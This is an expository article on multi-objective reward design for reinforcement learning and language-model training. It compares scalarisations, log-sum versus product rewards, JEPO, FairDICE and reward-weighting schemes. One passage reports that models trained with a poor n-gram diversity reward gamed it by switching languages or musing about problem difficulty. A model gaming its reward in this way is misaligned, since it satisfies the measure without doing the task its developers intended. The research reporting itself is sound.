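In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a *scalarisation* is a function that turns several rewards into one number. Averaging the scalarised value of each trajectory gives the *expected scalarised return* (ESR), and scalarising the average returns gives the *scalarised expected return* (SER). For the log-sum, ESR is $\mathbb{E}[\sum_i \log r_i]$, where $r_i$ is the return of one whole trajectory, and SER is $\sum_i \log J_i$.

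*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) called SER the standard formulation and gave an example where the two formulations disagree. One policy has average returns 1.5 times as high as another's on both objectives, but its scalarised return is zero in every episode. Which policy is better depends on whether the user cares about the long-run average or the individual episode.

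*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of where each suits. SER suits a company that processes thousands of video-editing jobs, because the company cares about average power use, throughput and delay. A patient who undergoes a treatment once cares about the utility of that one outcome, so ESR is the better fit.

By the same reasoning, the logarithm should be taken before averaging for the chat assistant if each user sees one response, because a harmless reply to one person does not compensate another for a harmful reply. A delivery van, however, may reach only one district per trip, so every trip scores badly for most districts, and taking the logarithm trip by trip would penalise every trip. The company wants balance over a week or a month, which average returns measure. Averaging first also suits an assistant whose reward terms apply to different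 requests, since a good poem should not earn a low reward because it contains no working code.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) describes a robot taxi with time for three moves before it must recharge. It can serve three rides in neighbourhood A, two in B, or one in each. The last plan has the largest product of ride counts, 1. But a taxi that tosses a coin between the first two plans averages 1.5 rides in A and 1 in B, and the product of those averages is 1.5. The coin toss therefore scores higher under SER, even though every shift leaves one neighbourhood without service and so has a product of zero. Peng and colleagues point out that an algorithm that comes close to the best SER gives no guarantee about ESR.

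Mertens and colleagues distinguish a third objective, the *return of scalarised rewards*, which applies the scalarisation function at every time step, rather than at the end of the trajectory, and then adds up the results. They illustrate the three timescales with a work schedule for three employees who share three jobs involving toxic substances. By their figures, and ignoring random variation, the most skilled employee absorbs 17.5 units a day in the most toxic job. This is below 25 units, around which the daily utility falls steeply, but the total over 30 days is 525, well above the corresponding monthly figure of 400. Giving the job to the next most skilled employee on some days would lower the first one's monthly total, but the replacement would absorb 28 units on each of those days. Mertens and colleagues report that the three criteria lead to different policies, and they argue that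 an employer needs all three at once, which existing methods do not provide.

### Maximising welfare within each episode

Optimising the average welfare of each episode is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, because the policy must take into account the rewards already collected as well as the current state. Peng and colleagues give an example in which the agent can earn further rewards of either (1, 1) or (10, 0), and the objective is the product of the two totals. For an agent that starts from nothing, the first option is better, with a product of 1 against 0. For an agent that has already collected (0, 10), the second option is better, because it leads to totals of (10, 10) and a product of 100, while the first leads to (1, 11) and a product of 11.

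In a paper that first appeared in 2022, Fan and colleagues show how much a policy without this memory can lose. In their example, one of $n$ users, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1. The agent then chooses one user to leave out and gives 1 to everyone else. A policy that remembers who received the first reward leaves that user out, so everyone ends with 1 and the geometric mean is 1. A policy that considers only the current state has to guess, so its geometric mean is $1/n$ on average.

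They also prove that the problem is APX-hard, which means that, under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best possible value on every instance. The proof treats a sequence of actions as a division of indivisible goods in which each step gives one item to one user. Maximising the geometric mean of the users' utilities in such a division is known to be APX-hard. The difficulty comes from ESR, since efficient methods exist for the geometric mean of the average returns.

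Their algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, stores a vector of estimated future rewards for each state and action. At each step, it adds this vector to the rewards collected so far in the episode and picks the action whose total has the highest welfare. This approximates ESR, because it uses the actual past rewards but only an average of future ones. Fan and colleagues prove that the stored values converge, but not that the resulting policy is optimal.

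The algorithm was tested in two simulated grid worlds, with results averaged over 50 runs with episodes of 10,000 actions. In one, a taxi earns a separate reward for each pair of pick-up and drop-off points. In the other, an agent gathers gold, gems and swords. The algorithm was compared with the best fixed weighted sum, a policy that used the same stored values but did not use past rewards, and a policy that switched between objectives at regular intervals.

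Welfare Q-Learning achieved the highest average Nash welfare in both worlds, though the paper shows the scores only as curves. The weighted sum came last in the taxi world, where no choice of weights produced rewards on every route. The switching policy came close there, but only after a search for a good switching interval, which was 227 steps. In the gathering world, the agent trained on the weighted sum neglected swords. When the value of a sword was raised to 50, that agent collected swords and ignored gems, while the mix collected under Welfare Q-Learning stayed about the same. An episode lasts 10,000 actions, so a taxi can spend long spells on one route and still be fair over the whole episode. A designer who wanted balance over a single journey would have to define a much shorter episode.

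Peng and colleagues later found an algorithm with a guarantee for a more limited class of problems. It rounds the accumulated rewards to a grid and computes the best action for each combination of state, rounded rewards and remaining time. For a fixed number of reward terms, its running time does not grow exponentially with the number of states. The guarantee requires a smooth welfare function. The geometric mean meets this requirement when returns are bounded, but the logarithm does not if returns can approach zero.

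### Maximising the logarithm of average returns

Kim and colleagues chose $\sum_i \log J_i$ for FairDICE. The average inside the logarithm makes this objective hard to estimate from a fixed dataset, so they maximise $\sum_i \log k_i$ instead and require each new variable $k_i$ to equal $J_i$, the average return of term $i$. The multiplier $\mu_i$ on each constraint acts as the weight on that reward term, and at the optimum $\mu_i = 1/k_i$. FairDICE learns these multipliers during training, which adds one number per term. In continuous problems, it then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those that serve the objective. A setting β controls how close the policy stays to the data.

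In the four-room grid, the log-sum was −10.77 for the policy trained on it and −17.33 for the policy trained on the plain sum. The random policy that produced the data scored −16.10, so training on the plain sum lowered the log-sum slightly while raising the total return from 0.024 to 0.086.

The original paper also reported strong results on simulated robots, but these do not count as evidence for the method. *[Re] FairDICE* (Adema, Galliamov and colleagues, 2026) reports an error in the published code for continuous control. The code should have multiplied each recorded action's log-probability by that action's own weight. Instead, it multiplied every log-probability by every weight and added up the products, so every action counted equally. As a result, the policy imitated the dataset, and neither the reward weights nor β affected it. Kim and colleagues confirmed the error and said they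 were revising their paper.

The error did not affect the grid worlds, and Adema and colleagues reproduced those results exactly once they had the original code. With the error corrected, performance on the simulated robots depended heavily on β, and most values gave worse policies than plain imitation. Even with β tuned, the method was only about as good as imitation on most datasets. It was clearly better on one, which contained expert data for a running robot called HalfCheetah. Tuning normally requires trying out policies in the environment, which a method for fixed datasets is supposed to avoid.

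The replication also tested how far the method can correct an unfair dataset. When 80 per cent of the goal visits in the four-room data went to one goal, Jain's fairness index peaked at 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for balanced data. In a new environment with 100 reward terms, FairDICE trained on random behaviour approached the performance of a policy designed to be fair, but it did not when trained on biased behaviour.

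Adema and colleagues note that because FairDICE averages returns before taking the logarithm, it can handle an occasional negative return as long as the average for that term is positive. If it took the logarithm of each return first, a single zero or negative return would make the objective undefined.

### Closing the gap with several samples

For a language model, the designer must also choose which rollouts to average over. If the average covers all prompts, good behaviour on one prompt can make up for bad behaviour on another. Averaging over the responses to each prompt, then taking the logarithm of each average and summing across prompts, prevents this.

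*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach with JEPO (Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization), which is designed to train models on questions that have a reference answer $a^*$ but no automatic checker, such as proofs. The model first writes a *chain of thought* $c$, a passage of reasoning, and the algorithm then computes the probability $q(c) = \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)$ that the model would give the reference answer next. The overall probability of that answer is the average of $q(c)$ over chains, so maximising its logarithm means maximising $\log \mathbb{E}_c[q(c)]$. Tang and colleagues note that samples do not give an unbiased estimate of this objective's gradient.

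The average of the logarithms, $\mathbb{E}_c[\log q(c)]$, is easier to work with, but by Jensen's inequality it is only a lower bound on the logarithm of the average. Suppose half of the model's chains make the answer certain and the other half give it a probability of 0.01. The logarithm of the average is $\log 0.505 = -0.68$, and the average logarithm is −2.30. Tang and colleagues express the gap as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The two distributions here are all the chains the model writes and the chains it writes when it reaches the reference answer. In the example, chains that make the answer certain are 50 per cent of the first distribution and 99 per cent of the second.

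JEPO narrows the gap by sampling $n$ chains, averaging their probabilities and taking the logarithm of the result:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(n)} = \mathbb{E}_{c_1, \dots, c_n}\Big[\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} q(c_j)\Big].$$

With $n = 1$, this is the average logarithm. As $n$ grows, it never decreases, and under mild conditions it approaches the logarithm of the average. In the example, it behaves as follows.

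| Number of chains, $n$ | Value of the bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | −2.30 |
| 2 | −1.49 |
| 4 | −0.95 |
| 8 | −0.76 |
| Limit | −0.68 |

The same formula works for any positive reward term, with $r_i$ in place of $q$, so a designer can set $n$ to choose a point between the two objectives.

The gradient of JEPO's objective has two parts. One is a policy gradient for the chains, with the logarithm of the group's average as the reward. The other arises because the model supplies the probabilities $q(c_j)$ itself, so training can differentiate them, which it cannot do with an outside grader. This second part equals

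$$\nabla_\theta \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_j q(c_j) = \sum_j \frac{q(c_j)}{\sum_k q(c_k)}\, \nabla_\theta \log q(c_j).$$

Maximizing the logarithm of the average probability trains the model to give the reference answer after each chain, with most of the weight on chains that already make that answer likely. Averaging the logarithms instead would give each of the $n$ chains the same weight, $1/n$.

To judge a single chain, JEPO takes the logarithm of the average answer probability over all $n$ chains and subtracts the logarithm of the average over the other $n-1$. If four chains have answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.0001, the last one lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.375, so its advantage is $\log 0.75 = -0.29$. If the algorithm took the logarithm of each chain separately, the advantage would be $\log 0.0001 - \log 0.5 = -8.5$. A single bad chain therefore has little effect when the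 averaging comes first, as was the case with policy B's low marks. Tang and colleagues also divide the advantages by their standard deviation and clip them to between −1 and 1, which removes some of this difference in practice.

In tests on the MATH collection of mathematics problems, with Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, averaging inside the logarithm clearly outperformed taking separate logarithms. Both methods used four chains per update, so the gain did not come from extra samples. On held-out problems, averaging inside the logarithm did about as well as reinforcement learning with an automatic answer checker, although reinforcement learning earned more reward on the training problems. Tang and colleagues also compared 1, 2, 4 and 8 chains and found that larger groups performed better for the same amount of change from the original model. But larger groups require more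 computation and make the policy-gradient part noisier because all the chains in a group share one reward.

It is less clear whether the tighter bound is worth this trouble. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) got good results across several models and datasets by taking the logarithm for each chain separately. But when they measure how probable a trained model makes the reference answer, they too average over chains before taking the logarithm, using 32 chains for their more precise estimate.

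## Training on the product compared with training on its logarithm

When each reward term has a single value for each policy, the product objective and the log-sum objective have the same best policy. Their gradients are also closely related. Write $P$ for the product $f_1 f_2 \cdots f_n$. Rearranging the derivative of $\log P$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta P = P\, \nabla_\theta \log P.$$

For one prompt, if the terms depend smoothly on the parameters, the gradients of the product and its logarithm therefore point in the same direction. The product's gradient is $P$ times as long, so it is shorter when the marks are between 0 and 1.

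### The vanishing gradient of the product

With two terms, the product rule gives $\nabla P = f_2 \nabla f_1 + f_1 \nabla f_2$, so each term's gradient is weighted by the value of the other term. In the gradient of the log-sum, each term's gradient is weighted by the inverse of that term's own value. The table gives these weights for the chat assistant at two levels of helpfulness.

| Helpfulness, harmlessness | $P$ | Product: weights on the two gradients | Log-sum: weights on the two gradients |
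|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 10 and 1.11 |
| 0.001, 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.9 and 0.001 | 1,000 and 1.11 |

Both objectives weight the weaker term more heavily by the same ratio, 9 to 1 in the first row and 900 to 1 in the second. But under the product, the weight on harmlessness falls a hundredfold between the rows, although harmlessness has not changed. Under the log-sum, that weight stays at 1.11 and the weight on helpfulness rises instead.

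With more terms, each weight in the product's gradient is the product of all the other terms. If ten terms all equal 0.1, every weight is $10^{-9}$, whereas every weight in the log-sum's gradient is 10.

The product's gradient gives helpfulness a large weight, 0.9, but that weight multiplies $\nabla f_1$, which is often tiny when $f_1$ is. Suppose one parameter $\theta$ controls helpfulness through the sigmoid function, $f_1 = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and harmlessness is fixed at 0.9. The slope of $f_1$ is $f_1(1-f_1)$, so the gradient of the product is $0.9 f_1 (1-f_1)$, or about 0.0009 when helpfulness is 0.001. The gradient of the log-sum at the same point is $1-f_1$, or about 1. With a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent takes about 80 steps to raise helpfulness from 0.001 to 0.5 on the log-sum and about 11,000 on the product. A much larger step size would speed up the start on the product,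 but it would be too large once $P$ had grown.

### Several prompts

Training normally uses many prompts at once. If $P(x)$ is the product for prompt $x$, the gradient of the summed products is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_x P(x) = \sum_x P(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log P(x).$$

With several prompts, each has its own scale factor, so the direction of the update changes too. For example, an easy prompt with rewards of 0.9 and 0.9 has a product of 0.81, and a hard one with rewards of 0.001 and 0.9 has a product of 0.0009. If their log-gradients are equally long and at right angles, training on the sum of logarithms moves the parameters at 45 degrees to each. Training on the product gives the easy prompt 900 times as much weight, so the update is less than a tenth of a degree from the easy prompt's own gradient.

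This neglect follows from the objective. If the marks are probabilities of passing two independent checks, the sum of their products is the expected number of prompts on which the assistant passes both. Doubling the hard prompt's product adds 0.0009 to that number. A designer who wants the highest average over a short training run may accept this neglect. It does more harm in a long training run, where a hard prompt might become easy if it received enough training early.

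The Adam optimiser removes part of the difference. It divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so shrinking all gradients by a factor of 1,000 leaves the step unchanged. With Adam, training on the product for a single prompt behaves much like training on the log-sum, as long as $P$ changes slowly and the gradients stay well above the small constant that Adam adds to the denominator.

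Adam cannot rescale each prompt's gradient separately, because it receives only their sum. If some parameters affected only the hard prompt, Adam would scale up their updates separately. But prompts share most parameters in a neural network, and the easy prompt's contribution dominates the gradient of each shared parameter.

### What group normalisation cancels

Group normalisation acts earlier, on the rewards of the rollouts for each prompt. Suppose the grader scores four responses to one prompt for helpfulness, $r_1$, and harmlessness, $r_2$, and the reward is the product $r_1 r_2$. The helpfulness scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and all four responses have the same harmlessness, $h$. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels $h$, so the best response has an advantage of 1.34 whatever $h$ is. With log-sum rewards, subtracting the mean removes $\log h$, and the best response has an advantage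 of 1.14. Either way, a low factor shared by all the responses doesn't shrink the advantages, so prompts with small products keep their influence.

The cancellation fails if $h$ is exactly zero. All the products are then zero, so the prompt gives no signal, even though the responses differ in helpfulness. A sum of the two marks would still rank them.

It also fails when the products are merely tiny, because implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation. If that constant is $10^{-4}$, the best response's advantage falls from 1.34 to 0.25 when $h$ is $10^{-4}$, and to 0.003 when $h$ is $10^{-6}$. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, the reference page for the GRPO code in its NeMo RL library, lists a function that normalises advantages with such a constant and skips samples whose standard deviation is zero. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes an option that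 turns the division off. Tiny products then give tiny updates again because, as the documentation warns, the size of an update depends directly on the raw scale of the rewards.

Rewards built from the logarithm of each sample have a different weakness, in that the term whose logarithm varies most within the group dominates the others. For example, a group might contain four responses, the last of which is harmful.

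| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Advantage with product | Advantage with log-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.12 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.07 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | 0.000001 | −1.57 | −1.73 |

Both rewards rank the four responses in the same order, but the product separates the three harmless ones more clearly. Under the log-sum, the one very low score raises the standard deviation so much that a response with helpfulness 0.9 is rewarded hardly more than one with 0.5. The designer may want this while harmful responses are common. But the logarithm also treats the gap between classifier outputs of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$ as ten times as large as the gap between 0.5 and 1, and classifiers are rarely reliable enough at such low values to justify that.

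### Probability and log-probability as rewards

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared a product with its logarithm directly. Their reward terms are the probabilities of single tokens, the word fragments from which a language model builds text. As in JEPO, the reward depends on the probability of a reference answer $a^*$ after a chain of thought $c$. For an answer of $m$ tokens, this probability is a product of $m$ terms:

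$$\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \pi_\theta(a^*_t \mid x, c, a^*_1, \dots, a^*_{t-1}).$$

The reward can be this probability, as in an earlier method called VeriFree, or its logarithm. The probability equals the average reward from sampling an answer and giving 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Training also differentiates the probabilities, and in that part of the gradient the identity applies to each chain separately. The log reward contributes the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)$, and the probability reward contributes the same gradient multiplied by the probability.

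The experiments used the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Two of the datasets, MATH and DeepScaleR, contain mathematics problems with short answers that a program can check. The other two, Alpaca (general instructions) and NuminaProof (the theorem-and-proof items from NuminaMath), have long answers. The baseline for each chain was the average reward of the other chains for the same prompt. The experiments did not divide by the standard deviation, so group normalisation could not hide a difference in scale. The optimiser was AdamW, a variant of Adam.

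On short answers, the two rewards did about equally well under greedy decoding, where the model gives its most likely answer. The figures below are for groups of 32 chains, averaged over two training runs. *Perplexity* measures how unlikely the reference answer is under the model, per token, so lower is better.

| Model and dataset | Greedy success, % (probability / log) | Sampled success, % (probability / log) | Perplexity (probability / log) |
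|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 44.2 / 43.3 | 41.4 / 34.7 | 7.14 / 2.21 |
| Qwen, MATH | 56.5 / 56.8 | 53.3 / 44.2 | 5.85 / 1.55 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 31.8 / 32.4 | 28.5 / 18.0 | 10.28 / 2.30 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.7 / 37.9 | 36.8 / 25.8 | 15.28 / 1.80 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer checker reached greedy success rates of 42.7, 55.9, 28.6 and 38.3 per cent on the same four rows. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that every variant based on probability or log-probability did better, but the log reward scored slightly lower for Qwen on DeepScaleR. Each figure comes from only two runs, so most of these gaps are too small to rank the methods. No method was consistently best with smaller groups of four chains either.

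When the model drew its answers at random from its own probabilities, its success rate was 7 to 11 percentage points lower with the log reward than with the probability reward, a gap too large to dismiss. The perplexities suggest that this is because the log reward penalises confident errors much more heavily. Raising a correct answer's probability from 0 to 0.01 barely changes the probability reward but greatly increases the log reward. A model trained on the log reward therefore spreads some probability over every plausible answer, and random sampling picks wrong ones more often. Which behaviour is preferable depends on whether the user wants one best answer, a random draw, or probabilities that reflect the model's uncertainty.

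The two rewards differ much more on long answers. Before training, Llama had a perplexity of 3.62 on NuminaProof. At that perplexity, a 100-token answer has a probability of about $10^{-56}$, which is too small for an ordinary 32-bit number to hold. The next table includes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to give the reference answer directly after the question, without a chain of thought.

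| Model and dataset | Perplexity before training | After probability reward | After log reward | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

The models learned nothing about proofs from the probability reward. AdamW did not fix this, as expected when the gradients from different prompts in a batch differ in size by many orders of magnitude. On Alpaca, where some answers are shorter, the probability reward made one model worse and the other slightly better.

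Another variant, which rewarded the average of the token probabilities instead of their product, suggests that the vanishing gradient can also be avoided without a logarithm. Its perplexities were 3.05, 2.78, 2.59 and 2.46, almost as good as those of the log reward. Averaging avoids the vanishing gradient because it sums over tokens, and no token's contribution to the sum depends on the others being likely. Dividing the log-probability by the length of the answer, so that long answers no longer earned rewards of larger magnitude, changed little on any of the four datasets.

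### Shortened reasoning

On long answers, the log reward only matched supervised fine-tuning, and it did so by nearly eliminating the chain of thought. Llama's chains on NuminaProof fell from an average of 474 tokens to 9, and Qwen's from 226 to 5. On Alpaca, Llama's fell from 134 to 14 and Qwen's from 84 to 17. These counts include formatting tokens, of which the supervised models produced 5. On the short-answer datasets, the chains also shrank early in training but recovered to about 300 tokens or more.

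To find out why, Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 chains for each of 100 problems from the untrained model. Among chains for the same problem, longer ones tended to give the reference answer a lower log-probability. On the proofs, pooling all the problems hid this pattern and gave a slightly positive correlation. But training compares each chain only with others for the same prompt, so only the pattern within each problem affects learning. The correlation disappeared when they used plain probabilities, because nearly all the values were close to zero.

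Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to keep the chains long with a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, and with a penalty for every token below a minimum length. Both penalties kept the chains long, but the answers became less probable. They also tried a warm start, in which the model first learned to give reference answers after its own chains. The chains then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, and perplexity stayed close to that of supervised fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues, who trained about ten times as long and with larger batches, had reported that JEPO eventually overtakes supervised fine-tuning on long answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two guesses about the cause, neither of which they regard as established. Long chains may take longer to train, or a model writing a long answer may have room to reason internally as it goes.

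Rewards without a logarithm also shortened the chains, so the logarithm is not the only cause. The average-probability reward shortened them just as much on NuminaProof, to 9 and 10 tokens, and the plain probability reward cut Qwen's chains on Alpaca to 17 tokens. On proofs, the models kept their long chains only under the reward that provided no learning signal.

### Factors of 0 and 1

When every factor is 0 or 1, the product is a logical AND, equal to 1 if all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise. *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such a reward to train models that reason in the language of the question. A response gets a reward of 1 only if its language, format and final answer are all correct.

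Requiring every condition at once prevents a model from trading one for another. For example, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters was trained with GRPO using rewards for format and accuracy but not language. It was then tested on MMATH, a multilingual benchmark, where an answer had to be both correct and in the right language to count. The model scored 30.9 per cent in English but zero in Arabic, French, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. Its average across all ten languages was 3.3 per cent, compared with 28.6 per cent for the full method and 26.3 per cent for GRPO with an added reward for language consistency. Most of the gain therefore came from adding a reward for language.

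Few rollouts succeed when the reward requires every condition to hold. If the three conditions hold independently with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, all three hold in 9 per cent of rollouts. The chance that every rollout in a group of eight fails is then 47 per cent, compared with 17 per cent if only the answer counted. Such a group gives no signal under group normalisation.

*Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance* keeps the reward unchanged and makes success more common by adding the first part of a worked solution, in the right language, to the prompt. The hint gradually shortens to nothing during training. Hints end early for a group of languages once enough of its prompts produce at least one rollout with a positive advantage. The method removes the hints because a model that always trains with them comes to depend on them. In a pilot study, a model trained with permanent hints earned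 more reward in training than one without hints, but did worse on the test.

### Multiplying or adding quality and diversity

Products of graded rewards behave like a softer AND. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DARLING, a method that aims to stop language models from giving nearly the same response every time. It multiplies each response's quality score by its diversity, which is the share of the other responses in the group that a trained classifier judges to differ from it in meaning. If two of four responses make the same joke, those two each have a diversity of 2/3 and the other two have 1.

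When quality is scored 0 or 1, as in mathematics, a wrong answer gets no reward however unusual it is, and a correct answer gets more reward if few others resemble it. If all the responses in a group have the same meaning, every diversity score is zero. Every product is then zero too, so the group gives no signal about quality either.

Li and colleagues also tested a sum of the two rewards, after putting both on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 10,000 user prompts. In AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, another language model judges the responses. The last column gives the number of distinct responses in the NoveltyBench test.

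| Reward | AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate, % | ArenaHard, creative writing, % | ArenaHard, hard prompts, % | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.9 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.28 |
| Quality only | 48.7 | 61.1 | 33.9 | 2.08 |
| Quality + diversity | 53.2 | 69.2 | 32.7 | 5.23 |
| Quality × diversity | 55.2 | 68.8 | 31.1 | 5.49 |

Adding the diversity reward made far more difference than the choice between sum and product. The product scored 2 points higher than the sum on AlpacaEval and slightly lower on both parts of ArenaHard, where the error ranges overlap. Li and colleagues chose the product mainly because it doesn't require matching scales or searching for mixing weights. They did not test a sum of logarithms.

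Multiplying the rewards did not prevent a bad diversity measure from hurting performance. When diversity was measured by counting unusual four-word sequences, models training on mathematics learned to switch languages or to muse about how hard the problem was. Their average success rate on a single attempt fell to 22.5 per cent, compared with 23.4 per cent from training on correctness alone and 26.9 per cent when diversity was measured with the classifier.

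DARLING also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The division scales up the differences between small products, but it can do harm when the grader is noisy. If the responses in a group are about equally good, most of the variation in their scores is noise, and dividing by a small standard deviation inflates that noise to the size of a real difference. Removing the division raised DARLING's AlpacaEval win rate from 51.6 to 55.2 per cent and its distinct responses from 3.35 to 5.49. It made almost no difference in mathematics, where the checker's 0/1 rewards contain no noise.

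### Reweighting the lagging reward directly

A designer who wants more effort to go to the weaker reward can also set the weights by an explicit rule and keep the sum. In August 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, proposed to weight each reward by how far its average is from its maximum. If $s_k$ is the average of reward $k$ over the current batch, rescaled so that its possible values run from 0 to 1, the weight is

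$$\tilde w_k = w_k (1 - s_k)^\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the effect. The method first standardises each reward separately within its group, then adds the results with these weights.

The rule resembles the inverse-value weight in the middle of the range but differs at both ends. The table compares the weight on the lower of two rewards with the weight on the higher one, for $\gamma = 1$.

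| Average rewards | Inverse-value weights | Weights by remaining room |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.001 and 0.9 | 900 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.99 | 1.1 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

The weight by remaining room never exceeds $w_k$, so it does not blow up when a reward is near zero. As a reward approaches its maximum, this weight keeps shifting effort away from it, which the logarithm hardly does. However, the designer must know the maximum of each reward. If the rule multiplied raw gradients, setting $\gamma = 1$ would minimise the sum of the squared shortfalls, but the actual method standardises the rewards separately, so it has no such simple objective.

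The weights can change whether training makes a response more or less likely. Suppose a response is above average on a nearly mastered reward, contributing +1.5 to its advantage, and below average on a lagging one, contributing −1. The remaining room is 0.1 for the first reward and 0.5 for the second. With $\gamma = 0$ the total is positive, so training makes the response more likely. The total changes sign at $\gamma = \log 1.5 / \log 5 \approx 0.25$, and for any larger $\gamma$ training makes the response less likely.

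Wang and colleagues compared their method with GDPO, which standardises rewards separately but keeps the weights fixed. They trained each configuration once, with rewards for correctness, brevity and sometimes format. Their method was more accurate in 12 of 15 comparisons, but its responses exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of them. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to give shorter answers, with two or three runs per method. Their method averaged 49.9 per cent accuracy on four benchmarks, against 42.6 for GDPO and 33.2 for GRPO. Another method, SAW, which sets its weights by how much each reward varies, reached 47.4 per cent with responses of the same length. The standard deviations across runs were about 2 points, so the lead over SAW is uncertain.

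A reward may also stay low because nothing can raise it. The rule counts the gap as room for improvement and keeps giving that reward weight, as the inverse-value weight would. The rule also does nothing to prevent a mastered reward from slipping back. On three of four programming benchmarks, the method passed more tests than GDPO, but on two of those three it also produced more programs that crashed.

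*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two other rules. One rewards progress in *hypervolume*, the volume of the region of reward space that the best checkpoints so far have surpassed. For a single checkpoint, this is the product of its rewards, each measured from a reference point. If a checkpoint enlarges the volume, the rule multiplies all the rewards in the next training step by a bonus factor of up to 2, and otherwise by 0.5. Since every rollout in the step receives the same factor, GRPO's group normalisation should cancel it almost completely, unless the training code adds something else to the reward. The differences the paper reports for this rule with GRPO are therefore hard to attribute to the rule.

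The other rule adjusts the weights using the rewards' gradients instead of their values. It computes the inner product of each reward's gradient with the sum of all the gradients, and raises the weights of rewards with a large inner product. These rewards can still improve, and improving them also helps the others. A reward stuck near zero with a gradient close to zero would get a large weight from the logarithm but little from this rule.

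Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems for accuracy, brevity and clarity. The weight on brevity soon dropped to about 0.2, because the model quickly learned to be brief, and most of the weight removed from brevity went to accuracy. With GRPO, adjusting the weights during training matched the accuracy of the best fixed weights, 0.836, and shortened the average response from 831 tokens to 650. With REINFORCE, accuracy rose from 0.764 to 0.802. With the leave-one-out baseline that Kwiatkowski and colleagues used, responses became shorter and clearer, but accuracy was 0.820, compared with 0.830 for the best fixed weights.

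## What happens when a term is close to zero

The slope of $\log f$ is $1/f$, and its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is $-1/f^2$. Both grow in magnitude without limit as $f$ approaches zero, and the curvature grows faster.

| $f$ | Slope of $\log f$ | Curvature of $\log f$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | −10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | −1,000,000 |

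Each step of gradient ascent uses a straight-line approximation of the objective, and the curvature measures how quickly that approximation fails. Near a maximum, gradient ascent converges only if the step size is below 2 divided by the magnitude of the curvature. That limit is 0.5 where the curvature is −4 but 0.000002 where it is −1,000,000. A step size that works for moderate values of a term can therefore be far too large for small ones, and one small enough for the smallest values makes hardly any progress elsewhere.

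### Overshooting

The objective $\log x + \log(1-x)$, for two terms that share one resource, has its maximum at $x = 1/2$. The curvature there is −8, so a step size of 0.01 is well below the limit of 0.25, and each step near the maximum removes 8 per cent of the remaining distance. At $x = 0.001$, however, the slope is

$$\frac{1}{0.001} - \frac{1}{0.999} \approx 999.$$

The same step size now moves $x$ by about 10, to about 9.99. The second logarithm is undefined there because $1-x$ is negative, so training software typically reports the objective as "not a number". The formula for the slope still gives a finite value, about +0.21, so further steps move $x$ even further from the domain.

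Lowering the step size to 0.001 only delays the failure. The first step moves $x$ to about 0.999999, just inside the domain. The second term is now close to zero, so the slope is about −999,000, and the next step moves $x$ to about −998, outside the domain.

For a term with slope $1/f$, a step size of $\eta$ changes $f$ by $\eta/f$, which is a fraction $\eta/f^2$ of its value. To keep that fraction constant, $\eta$ must be proportional to $f^2$. In the example, gradient ascent with a step size of $x^2/2$ takes 16 steps to get from 0.001 to above 0.4, while a fixed step size of $10^{-6}$, which roughly doubles $x$ in the first step, takes about 140,000 steps.

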